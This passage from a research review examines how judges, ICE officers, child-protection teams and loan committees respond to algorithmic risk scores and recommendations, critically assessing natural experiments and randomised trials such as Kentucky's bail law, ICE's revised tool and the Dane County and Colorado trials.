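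The recommendation may also have given judges information about how dangerous defendants were. The label "moderate" doesn't come with a percentage, so a judge who learns that the legislature wants moderate-risk defendants released may conclude that they are less dangerous than she had assumed. This explanation doesn't fit misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors well, since nobody thought them dangerous, but it could account for some of the change near the upper boundary.

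In an older study that Albright cited, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low by accident still affected the sentences that judges imposed. Because an arithmetic mistake contains no information about the defendant, this effect shows that judges deferred to the recommendation itself. However, the judges presumably didn't know about the mistakes and may have thought they were following a sound guideline.

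### More change in bail than in release

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the same Kentucky law using more than a million criminal cases and found much less impressive results. The law changed how judges set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. The changes in bail then wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits.

These findings are compatible with Albright's because release without money bail and release are different outcomes. Suppose the law leads judges to drop money bail for 15 more defendants in every 100. If 11 of those 15 would have paid bail and gone home anyway, only four more people get out of jail. The other 11 benefit by keeping their money, but the jail population would barely change. Kentucky judges could also lower the bail of anyone who had not paid within 24 hours, which would have freed some defendants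 even without the law.

The fading is harder to reconcile with the idea that recommendations work by lowering blame. The law stayed in force, so the protection it offered judges should have lasted. Perhaps judges discovered that voters and newspapers didn't accept "the law recommended it" as an excuse. Or perhaps they noticed the advice only while it was new. Albright's main estimates average over the two years after the law, so they can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

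Stevenson also found that missed court dates and crime before trial went up. This doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because almost any policy that releases more people will lead to more missed court dates, and legislators may have thought the increases acceptable. But supporters of risk tools had hoped to avoid such a trade-off. Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated in their bail study that a model deciding by itself could cut the jail population by 42% without any increase in crime. Such a gain requires judges to release safer people and detain riskier ones. Kentucky's law recommended leniency for nine in ten defendants, which mostly encouraged judges to release more people and gave them little help in deciding whom to release.

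### Virginia's judges had other aims

Virginia gave judges risk assessments to use when sentencing people for felonies, with recommendations about whom to divert from prison. State officials hoped to reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing, but that this produced no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

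Judges overrode 57% of the recommendations to divert a defendant from prison and 27% of the recommendations against it. Stevenson and Doleac conclude from this pattern that judges had aims other than the one the tool served. This is unsurprising, because a sentence is partly a punishment for what someone has already done. For example, a 19-year-old may get a high score because young people reoffend more often. A judge can fully accept that forecast and still reject the recommendation because she sees his age as a reason for mercy.

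Judges also differ widely around the average. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, published by the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac wrote that some judges follow the advice most of the time and others only rarely. If so, two similar defendants in neighbouring courtrooms may be treated quite differently even though the same software scores them both. Because Virginia's judges received the score and the recommendation together, the study measures their combined effect.

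### "Release" disappears from an immigration tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers are much less independent than judges. When they decide whether to hold someone who faces deportation, they use the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates the person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Officers could disagree if they gave a reason, and a supervisor made the final decision.

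On June 5, 2017, ICE removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment system could make. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) quotes the agency's explanation that it wanted to bring its procedures into line with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. The article's full headline says the system now recommended detention "100% of the time", a slight exaggeration because the system could still refer cases to supervisors.

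Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5% after the risk tool was revised. The new version recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, and officers followed that recommendation almost as often as before. If they had been judging each case for themselves, they would probably have rejected far more detention recommendations, because these now covered people for whom the old version would have recommended release. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

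The drop is surprisingly large given that, according to Hausman, officers had overridden "release" recommendations well over half the time before the change, while almost never overriding "detain". But releases were already so rare that the few "release" recommendations officers accepted could make up a large share of them. Suppose that, in every 100 cases, the tool recommends release in 12, officers agree in five of those, and they release 10 people overall. Removing the recommendation could then eliminate up to five releases, or half the total.

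Hausman's design tests for a sudden jump in decisions on the date of the software change, and assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed abruptly then. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, give some reason for caution. They analysed records of 33,413 cases from ICE's New York City office, which the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Officers there began to reject the tool's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after Trump took office and four months before the software change. A gradual decline need not produce a jump on June 5, but a plain comparison of the spring with the autumn would attribute to the software some of the change that politics had already caused.

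Even if the software caused the whole drop, Hausman says that the data do not allow him to measure how much each change to it mattered. ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk of fleeing, and it cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. An officer might therefore have seen a higher risk score as well as different advice in July than for a similar case in May, and might no longer have been able to refer the decision to a supervisor. Kentucky is more informative on this point because its risk levels stayed the same.

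By then the ICE score was hardly a forecast. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that it tied detention to the government's enforcement policy instead of to risk. From February 2015, for example, the tool's rating of flight risk depended largely on when someone had entered the country, and much less on family, work and a stable address. A "high flight risk" rating therefore often reflected whom the government most wanted to deport, even if an officer read it as a prediction that the person would disappear.

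### How officers' objections changed the tool

The Obama administration had introduced ICE's tool partly to make detention less common. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) traces the results in records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Under one early version, officers objected in about a third of the cases the tool rated a low danger to the public and about a fifth of those it rated a high danger.

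ICE responded to the objections by changing the tool. A January 2014 memo announced changes intended to reduce how often supervisors had to override it. The new version put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people received a low rating. A year later, as Koulish and Evans describe, ICE also stopped the tool from recommending that anyone be offered release on bond. Overall, the changes moved the tool towards what officers had wanted, although the 2015 version also gave less weight to minor traffic offences such as driving without a licence.

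Under the version ICE used in 2015 and 2016, officers objected to fewer than 2% of high-danger ratings and to between 18% and 20% of low-danger ones. ICE had changed the algorithm to agree with officers more often, so the falling rate of objections was not evidence that they had learned to trust it. An agency that treats every override as an error to remove will eventually have a tool that predicts its staff's preferences, with the same weakness as the models trained to imitate judges.

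Koulish and Calvo call the gap in objections between low and high ratings "punitive bias". The gap alone is weak evidence of bias, because officers who met the person may have known something that the tool did not, and low ratings may have been wrong more often than high ones. A better test is the officers' union's endorsement of Donald Trump for president on September 26, 2016. Officers objected to an average of 26% of low-danger ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but to 43.5% on the day after the endorsement and 53.1% on the next day. The algorithm did not change that week, and it is hard to see how the people in custody could have changed so quickly.

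### Forecasts without advice

Richard Berk's 2017 study evaluated the effects of giving Pennsylvania's parole board forecasts without recommendations. A machine-learning model predicted whether each prisoner, if released, would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent one or not arrested. Berk found that the forecasts had no apparent effect on the overall release rate, but they seemed to change which prisoners the board released. Rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crime appeared to fall.

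His comparison assumes that whether the board had a forecast for a prisoner was close to random. The result for rearrests needs further assumptions, because nobody can observe how the prisoners who stayed inside would have behaved if released. Kentucky's recommendation raised the total number of lenient decisions, whereas Pennsylvania's forecasts, if his findings hold, changed who was released but not how many. This difference would be expected if officials used forecasts mainly to rank people and recommendations to set the cutoff, but two states with different tools and different decisions are not enough to establish that.

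Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a child-protection agency in a large county in the western United States. The agency's tool is similar to Allegheny County's, which Vaithianathan helped to develop. It gives each referral a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the child will be removed from home within two years, along with a colour and a category from "very low" to "very high". The agency told its staff to treat the score as one more piece of information and to discuss each case as before.

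Teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers met in the morning or the afternoon and had about 15 minutes for each referral. They could close it, send it for an informal assessment or order a formal investigation. From December 2021, a technical limitation in the county's computer system meant the score could appear only in the morning sessions. If the difference between morning and afternoon teams' decisions would otherwise have stayed constant, any change in that difference should be due to the score.

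The study reports small effects but describes their direction inconsistently. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score led teams to take up fewer low-risk referrals and had no effect on higher-risk ones. In one passage, however, they attribute a slight overall fall to teams taking up *more* low-risk referrals, which would raise the overall rate. Their regression tables give two other results. The figures below come from the regressions with the most controls and show the percentage-point change in how often teams took up a referral for an assessment or investigation.

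| Risk category | When the score was available | When the team used the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

The "available" column is the more trustworthy because supervisors chose whether to consult the score and may have done so in unusual cases. It suggests that the score brought decisions slightly closer to the forecast, as fewer low-risk referrals and more high-risk ones went forward. That would be a sensible response to new information, but the paper's conclusion is slightly different, and the estimated fall for very-low-risk referrals is small enough to be due to chance.

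The claims about what happened next to these families have similar problems. Haim and Vaithianathan say that low-risk families became more likely to receive the informal assessment, but in the same fully controlled estimates, the share of referrals sent to that track fell by between 5 and 8 percentage points in the two lowest categories. Fewer children were reported again within two years when teams had used the score, according to one table, but in another the share reported again rose from 51% to 56%.

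The study's design also makes its results hard to interpret. After the tool arrived, morning teams took up 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. Seeing the score may have made teams much more likely to act, or morning teams may always have been readier to act, perhaps because they receive different kinds of reports. The records from before December 2021 cannot settle this because they do not reliably show which session handled a referral. The paper describes its method as difference-in-differences, which needs that information, but also lists as a limitation that unreliable timestamps made such a design impossible. We can safely conclude little from the study except that a score without advice did not transform these teams' decisions.

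That would not be surprising, because the score reflects the family's history and ignores the allegation that the team has met to discuss. A team with a worrying new report therefore has good reason to set aside a low score. Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the effects weakened over time, even though teams consulted the score increasingly often. They suggest that staff may have learned from the tool, or may have kept opening it but stopped taking it seriously. If staff did learn from it, the afternoon teams would have improved too, because the same staff worked in both sessions, and the comparison would have missed a lasting benefit.

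### When a colour works like advice

The agency chose not to say what staff should do with each category. But a supervisor who sees a referral turn from orange to red might take the change as an instruction to investigate. Haim and Vaithianathan tested for this effect by comparing referrals just above and just below each of the four boundaries between categories. They assumed that families on either side of a boundary are nearly the same apart from the colour and label on the screen.

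They found no effect at most of the boundaries. Crossing from "high" to "very high", where orange becomes red, was associated with more referrals taken up and more formal investigations. Crossing from "very low" to "low" was associated with fewer referrals taken up, the opposite of what we would expect if people read a higher category as advice to act.

That odd result is a reason to doubt the other one. Four boundaries and two outcomes make eight comparisons, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would occur about a third of the time. The comparisons also included families whose predicted probability was as far as 10 percentage points from a boundary. Some boundaries were only 15 points apart, so the same family could count as just above one and just below the next. Narrower comparisons would have left too few cases.

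Red may still have had an effect, since it is the most alarming colour on the screen and a supervisor who closes a red referral has the most to explain if a child is later hurt. This could be checked against the afternoon sessions, when teams saw no colours. If their decisions jumped at the same boundary, something other than the colour must have caused it. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report that comparison.

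## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and lending

Randomised trials avoid many of the problems with natural experiments because the cases that come with a score are chosen at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Few agencies have agreed to run one on real cases.

### Dane County's coin toss

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The official setting bail received a printout from the tool only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

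The official mainly chose between a signature bond, which lets someone leave jail on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must pay before release. The printout listed the PSA's scores, the person's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's Decision Making Framework (DMF), a set of rules that turns scores into advice. The trial therefore compared providing a forecast, a recommendation and a summary of criminal history together with providing no printout.

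Court commissioner Jason Hanson held the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). PBS Wisconsin reported on another commissioner, Brian Asmus, using the tool in May 2018, but the trial mainly shows how Hanson responded to it. Having thousands of cases makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show what a different judge would have done.

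Hanson told the researchers that he read the score for missing court and the record of missed dates first, then checked whether the person already had a case pending, and then looked at the score for a new arrest. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected that it came from a local debate about community standards for which people may not have had time to prepare. The published papers analyse the effect of "recommendations", but Hanson, the printout's main reader, used it mostly as a forecast and a source of facts. The recommendation still had some force in the courtroom, because Hanson would ask why if a prosecutor proposed something different.

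### Agreement of 70% before anyone saw the advice

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first case in the study. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a slightly updated version of the same data. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts they report.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
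|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool advised cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool advised a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In the trial, the commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9% of the time even when he had not seen it, because he and the tool were looking at much the same criminal records. That figure therefore does not measure how often he followed the PSA. Showing him the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), a net change of about one decision in 18.

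The printout made decisions harsher where the tool advised cash bail and more lenient where it advised a signature bond. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail does not show the tool's effect. Imai and colleagues also found what they call only suggestive evidence that the effect differed by sex. The share of women who got signature bonds was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, while the share of men was 74% without it and 72% with it. With 400 women in the data, this difference could easily be chance.

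### The judge, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They can't observe needless cash bail directly, because of the selective-labels problem, but random assignment lets them compare how often it happened in the two groups.

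Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Because the groups were formed at random, roughly the same number in each, N, would behave on a signature bond. N is unknown, but the records show how many people with signature bonds did behave, say 550 in the group without printouts and 560 in the group with them. The number of needless cash bails is then N − 550 without printouts and N − 560 with them, so the printouts prevented about ten, whatever N is.

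Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout had no significant effect on the error rate, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

The method assumes that the printout can affect defendants' behaviour only by changing whether they get a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the trial's design as guaranteeing this, but the interim report gives two reasons for doubt. The commissioner and the lawyers discussed the printout aloud in front of the defendant. And when released defendants went to the county's supervision office, staff generally used the supervision level recommended on the printout if there was one, and otherwise chose the level themselves. If closer supervision gets people to court, the printout could change their behaviour without changing their bail. Outcomes in the two groups were so similar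 that these problems probably mattered little, unless they happened to offset a real effect.

It is harder to judge how the tool would have done alone. The PSA never set anyone's bail by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range. In the group without printouts, the commissioner and the tool disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, so what the person did next is on record. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash bail, so nobody can know how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

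A range can still show whether the tool would have made more mistakes than the judges. Suppose 50 of the 195 people got into trouble. The tool would have avoided those 50 mistakes but required cash bail from 145 people who didn't need it, for a net of 95 more mistakes. Even if it was right about all 89 of the unknown cases, it would still have made six more mistakes than the judges.

The actual ranges show that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioner did. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) calculated how the comparison depends on the weight given to each mistake. The commissioner was clearly better than the tool if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a signature bond followed by a missed court date. When the outcome was violent crime instead, he was clearly better at any ratio above 0.35.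 They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in about 25%. Dane County could have made the recommendations less harsh by moving the cut-offs, without changing the scores. The comparison therefore tests the model and the county's cut-offs together, and the cut-offs may be the main problem.

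Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, decide the same cases. It too imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioner. But the model had only 12 facts about each person, while the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and could question the lawyers.

### Decisions moved and outcomes did not

These results all come from the first year of the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full 30 months, with two years of follow-up. The printout moved decisions modestly but significantly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Most of that difference came from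 more people getting bail of $500 or less.

Outcomes were similar with and without the printout. In printout cases, 28% of people had new criminal activity on record before their case ended, compared with 27% in the others. Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

Hanson would not have expected this result. In December 2019, before there were any final results, one of the researchers asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. "I'd be astonished," he replied. He thought the PSA had improved his decisions and called it the best tool he had. Courts often judge a tool by asking the people who use it, and his answer is a good reason not to rely on their opinions.

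Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Alternatively, the type of bail may have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The choice of bail didn't affect the outcome for the other 95%, so even a perfect forecast could not have improved overall outcomes much.

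Better forecasts might help in the first case but would be almost useless in the second. But the second explanation covers only crime and missed court dates. A commissioner who knew for certain which defendants would attend court and commit no crime could still have spared many of them from paying bail or waiting in jail.

The printout did have one clear effect. Greiner and colleagues report that the type and amount of bail varied much less in cases with a printout. A county might value this for its own sake, since it suggests that a person's bail depended less on chance, though more uniform decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

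A similar trial in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa offered a chance to learn whether judges elsewhere respond as Hanson did. Access to Justice Lab (2019), the Harvard group that ran the Dane County trial, describes how the Iowa judges had the PSA in some cases but not in others. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) reported that state lawmakers voted to end the pilot programme immediately. The governor's veto let it continue only until the end of the year, which limited what researchers could do.

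### A score without advice in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a trial of a tool that gave child-protection workers a risk score but no recommendation. The trial covered 4,681 children, named in 2,832 referrals, in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people decided which referrals to investigate, and they chose about 30%. After someone read out the allegation, a team member opened the tool. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a randomly chosen group of families, with the highest score most prominent, and no score for the rest.

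Like the score used in Allegheny County, this one predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. It is based mostly on the family's history with child protection and does not use the new allegation. The screen also showed the predicted probability of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Workers seem to have talked only about the 1-to-20 score, and so used the ranking rather than the forecast.

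The teams did not have to look at the score, and no default decision depended on it. They still wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not directly affect, to find out whether children were better off. Children whose families were in the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a fall of 0.034 from an average of 0.166 per child. This is the study's best-known result but not its most statistically certain. Its p-value is 0.068, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

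The main outcome was an index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, such as those involving drugs or self-harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group, with a p-value of 0.046. Grimon and Mills had named the six measures in advance, but not the formula for combining them. A simple count of the relevant visits was 13% lower in the score group, with a p-value of 0.10, so the evidence for a benefit looks a little weaker under another reasonable way of combining the measures.

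Still, there are good reasons to take the result seriously. All six measures fell. The tool was also temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children in the score group, and those children did no better than the ones whose families had no score. They probably would have done better if the benefit had come from something other than seeing the score.

### A child's risk and the benefit of a visit

Teams carried out the same total number of investigations whether or not they saw the score, and in both cases children with high scores were about as likely to get a visit as children with low ones. So the result can't be explained by teams investigating more of the high-scoring children.

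Among children with the same score, teams that saw the score chose different ones to investigate. Among children whose families the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The agency investigated none of these families in either group, so the most likely reason is that teams with the score were better at recognising which families they could leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

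Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool forecasts a child's level of risk, while the teams also considered how much a visit would reduce that risk.

In this county, a child's risk score could easily differ from the need for an investigation. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. Training for the trial included similar examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may have a low score, yet state law requires an investigation. Another child may have a long history and a high score, but the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

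The teams' notes offer some evidence of how a score could help without anyone simply following it. When teams could see the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior" or "new". Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more time to ask what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

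This account is plausible, but the trial did not measure how much each child would gain from a visit. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a written summary of the history and no score.

This result suggests that managers can be misled if they check whether staff "use" a tool by comparing decisions with scores. In Colorado, they would have found almost no relationship, and might have scrapped a tool that was probably protecting children or made high scores trigger a mandatory investigation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than such a rule would have. They relied on simulations for this estimate because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

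They also report that the score nearly removed a large racial gap in investigations of children with below-average scores. Among these children, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain because the whole study included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

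### More foster care for the highest scores

A newer trial found almost the opposite pattern. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examines 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' case files came with a risk score. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

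Their abstract doesn't say which outcome the "risk score" predicts, and the meaning of the results depends on it. If the score predicts future reports of maltreatment, supervisors acted on a warning and reports became less common, as should happen with a useful forecast. If it predicts foster-care placement, as the Colorado and Allegheny scores do, showing people the score made placement more likely.

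A forecast can lead to good decisions even if it helps to bring about the outcome it predicts. The extra children who entered foster care may have been in danger that supervisors used to miss. The fall in later reports supports this reading, but it has other possible explanations. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so more placements could reduce reports even if some were unnecessary. Reports could also have fallen because the extra services helped families whose children stayed at home.

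Hospital records would be a better test. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no clear effect on repeat reports, even though hospital records suggested that injuries fell. Their study was too small to detect a moderate change in removals, so the two trials don't necessarily conflict. The decisions also differed. A Colorado team was choosing whom to visit, so a mistake meant an unnecessary investigation or a missed one, whereas an unnecessary foster-care placement separates a child from their family.

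### Credit committees that knew a score was coming

Lending is convenient for trials because banks can usually learn within a few years whether a loan was a good decision. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), the economists Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar worked with a bank that lends to small businesses and relied on its staff's knowledge of applicants. They randomly gave credit scores to the bank's loan committees. Committees with scores got more done and left fewer decisions to managers, and lending became more profitable.

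Committees also put in more effort when they only expected to see a score later, before it had given them any information about the applicant. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores give people a reason to make better use of what they already know, perhaps because a careless judgement looks worse beside an independent number. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, by contrast, officials discard their private information because they fear contradicting a tool. Timing may explain the difference, because a committee that has to form a view before the score arrives cannot simply copy it.

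In the experiment reported in *Machine + Man* (2020), lenders had a model's output, and a randomly chosen group could adjust it. Costello, Down and Mehta concluded that human discretion can improve on an AI lending model. Paravisini and Schoar's trial with credit committees instead measured what a score adds to people's judgement.

### How often an official meets the tool

Trial designers must decide how many of an official's cases will come with a score. Their choice can change the result, because officials apply what they learn in one case to later ones.

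Hanson said that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases without a printout. He could rarely be sure, because the staff who prepared the printouts had searched more records than he had. But if his guesses were often close, the trial compared cases where he saw the score with cases where he could roughly guess it.

Suppose an official decides 30% of cases wrongly without risk scores and would decide 24% wrongly if every case had one. During a trial, half of the cases have scores. The official learns from them that old missed court dates matter less than he had thought, applies this to the cases without scores, and gets 27% of those wrong. The measured improvement is then 3 percentage points, the difference between 27% and 24%, although adopting the tool would reduce his error rate by 6 points.

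The bias can also go the other way. An official who sees a score on one file in ten may study it carefully, but barely glance at it once every file has one. A small pilot would then overstate the full programme's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores how judges' behaviour can distort a trial's results. It takes the Dane County data, replaces the real decisions with those of simulated judges who have various biases, and recalculates the average effect. This shows how far an estimate might be off, but it can't establish whether Hanson had any of those biases.

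Repeat cases cause a related problem. Dane County assigned cases instead of people, so someone arrested twice could have a printout at one hearing and none at the next, when the commissioner might still remember the earlier scores. The published papers count only each person's first case, which avoids this problem but not Hanson's more general learning. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills kept each family in the same group for the whole trial, even if it was reported again. They contrast this with an earlier child-protection trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, which assigned scores by team and day, so a family that came back often was increasingly likely to have had a score at some point.

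Grimon and Mills also checked whether the tool had affected families without scores. They found no evidence that these families did better or worse on days when more of the other families had scores, though the estimates are imprecise. If workers had been learning from the tool, the gap between the groups should have narrowed over time. It was steady for the first three quarters of the trial and disappeared in the last. Workers may have been learning, or the last families to join may have had too little time left for a difference in hospital visits to show up.

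A trial could measure the effect of exposure to scores by varying how often officials see them. Some might see scores in a tenth of their cases, others in half and others in nearly all. If officials learn from the scores they see, the first group should make more mistakes in its unscored cases than the third. Such a trial would need dozens of officials. Colorado's 170 workers might have been enough, but Dane County's hearings involved too few officials.

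### The trial that nobody has run

None of these trials randomised a forecast against a recommendation on real cases. The Dane County trial compared providing both with providing neither, and the child-protection trials compared a score with no score. Comparing Colorado's apparent success with a bare score to Dane County's failure with a score and advice would not show whether the advice made the difference, because the officials, decisions and outcomes were all different, and Hanson paid little attention to the advice anyway. Albright's study of Kentucky is still the closest thing to a test, but it relied on a change in the law rather than randomisation.

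A court could run the missing trial by randomly assigning cases to three groups, with no printout, scores alone, or scores and a recommendation. Suppose decisions would match the recommendation in 75% of cases when judges see only the scores and in 79% when they also see the recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the court would need about 1,730 cases in each group, or 5,200 in total, and somewhat more if some people have several cases. Dane County's trial took in 2,262 arrests in its first year, a rate that would give about 5,650 over 30 months, so it could have measured the recommendation's separate effect by leaving it off some of the printouts.

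## How officials use scores in daily work

Few agencies run trials, but many keep records of what a tool recommended and what the official then did. They can use these records to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that officials did not follow. Researchers have also interviewed officials and watched them work to learn how they interpret scores.

### What an override rate can show

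Suppose a loan officer and a model, working separately, would reach the same decision on 85 of 100 applications. The bank then starts showing her the model's recommendations, and they agree on 90. Her 10% override rate can make her seem more reliant on the model than she is, because she would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. Seeing the recommendations reduced disagreements from 15 to 10, a net change of one third.

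The five is a net figure, because seeing the recommendation may have led her to agree with the model in eight cases and disagree with it in three others. To find either number, the bank would have to learn what she would have decided without the recommendation, for example by hiding it on some applications at random. The Dane County trial did this, and showing the printout reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth.

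A low override rate is also weak evidence that the advice is good. A model trained on a loan officer's past decisions will rarely give recommendations that differ from her own judgment, even if that judgment leads her to keep refusing people who would have repaid. The agency may have adjusted the tool to suit its staff, as US immigration officials did. The rate can also be low because an override needs a supervisor's signature, or because staff have stopped reading the files.

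High override rates are just as ambiguous. Kentucky's judges went against more than half of the recommendations they received, but they may have agreed with every risk level and still thought the advice too lenient.

### Whether judges' overrides improved decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges' overrides improved bail decisions. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention whenever the new-arrest score was 6. Otherwise it recommended release, usually with regular check-ins.

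Judges overrode 12% of the tool's release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall. More of these overrides led to detention than to release, because the tool recommended release about five times as often as detention. In every 100 cases, judges detained about ten people and released about eight against the tool's advice.

Some of these overrides were not disagreements with the tool. Angelova and colleagues counted people as detained if they could not pay their bail, so a judge who set a modest sum and expected the defendant to go home could be counted as overriding a release recommendation. In about 8% of cases, a pretrial officer had advised the judge to go against the tool, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who followed that advice was also counted as overriding the tool.

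Angelova and colleagues measured the quality of each judge's decisions by comparing the judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the people she released with the 80% who had the lowest scores. Because the release rate is the same, the comparison depends only on whom the judge released. They evaluated both groups by misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. This is a fairer test for these judges than it would be for Virginia's sentencing judges, because the law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

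### Estimating what detained people would have done

Angelova and colleagues addressed the selective-labels problem by using the court's nearly random assignment of judges to people arrested at the same time and place. These judges see similar mixes of defendants but release different shares of them.

Among defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, one judge might release 80% and see 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and sees 13%. If no judge releases everyone, researchers can extend the line through these figures to a 100% release rate, which gives an estimated misconduct rate of about 14% for the whole group. Repeating this for other cut-offs shows how the tool would have performed at each release rate.

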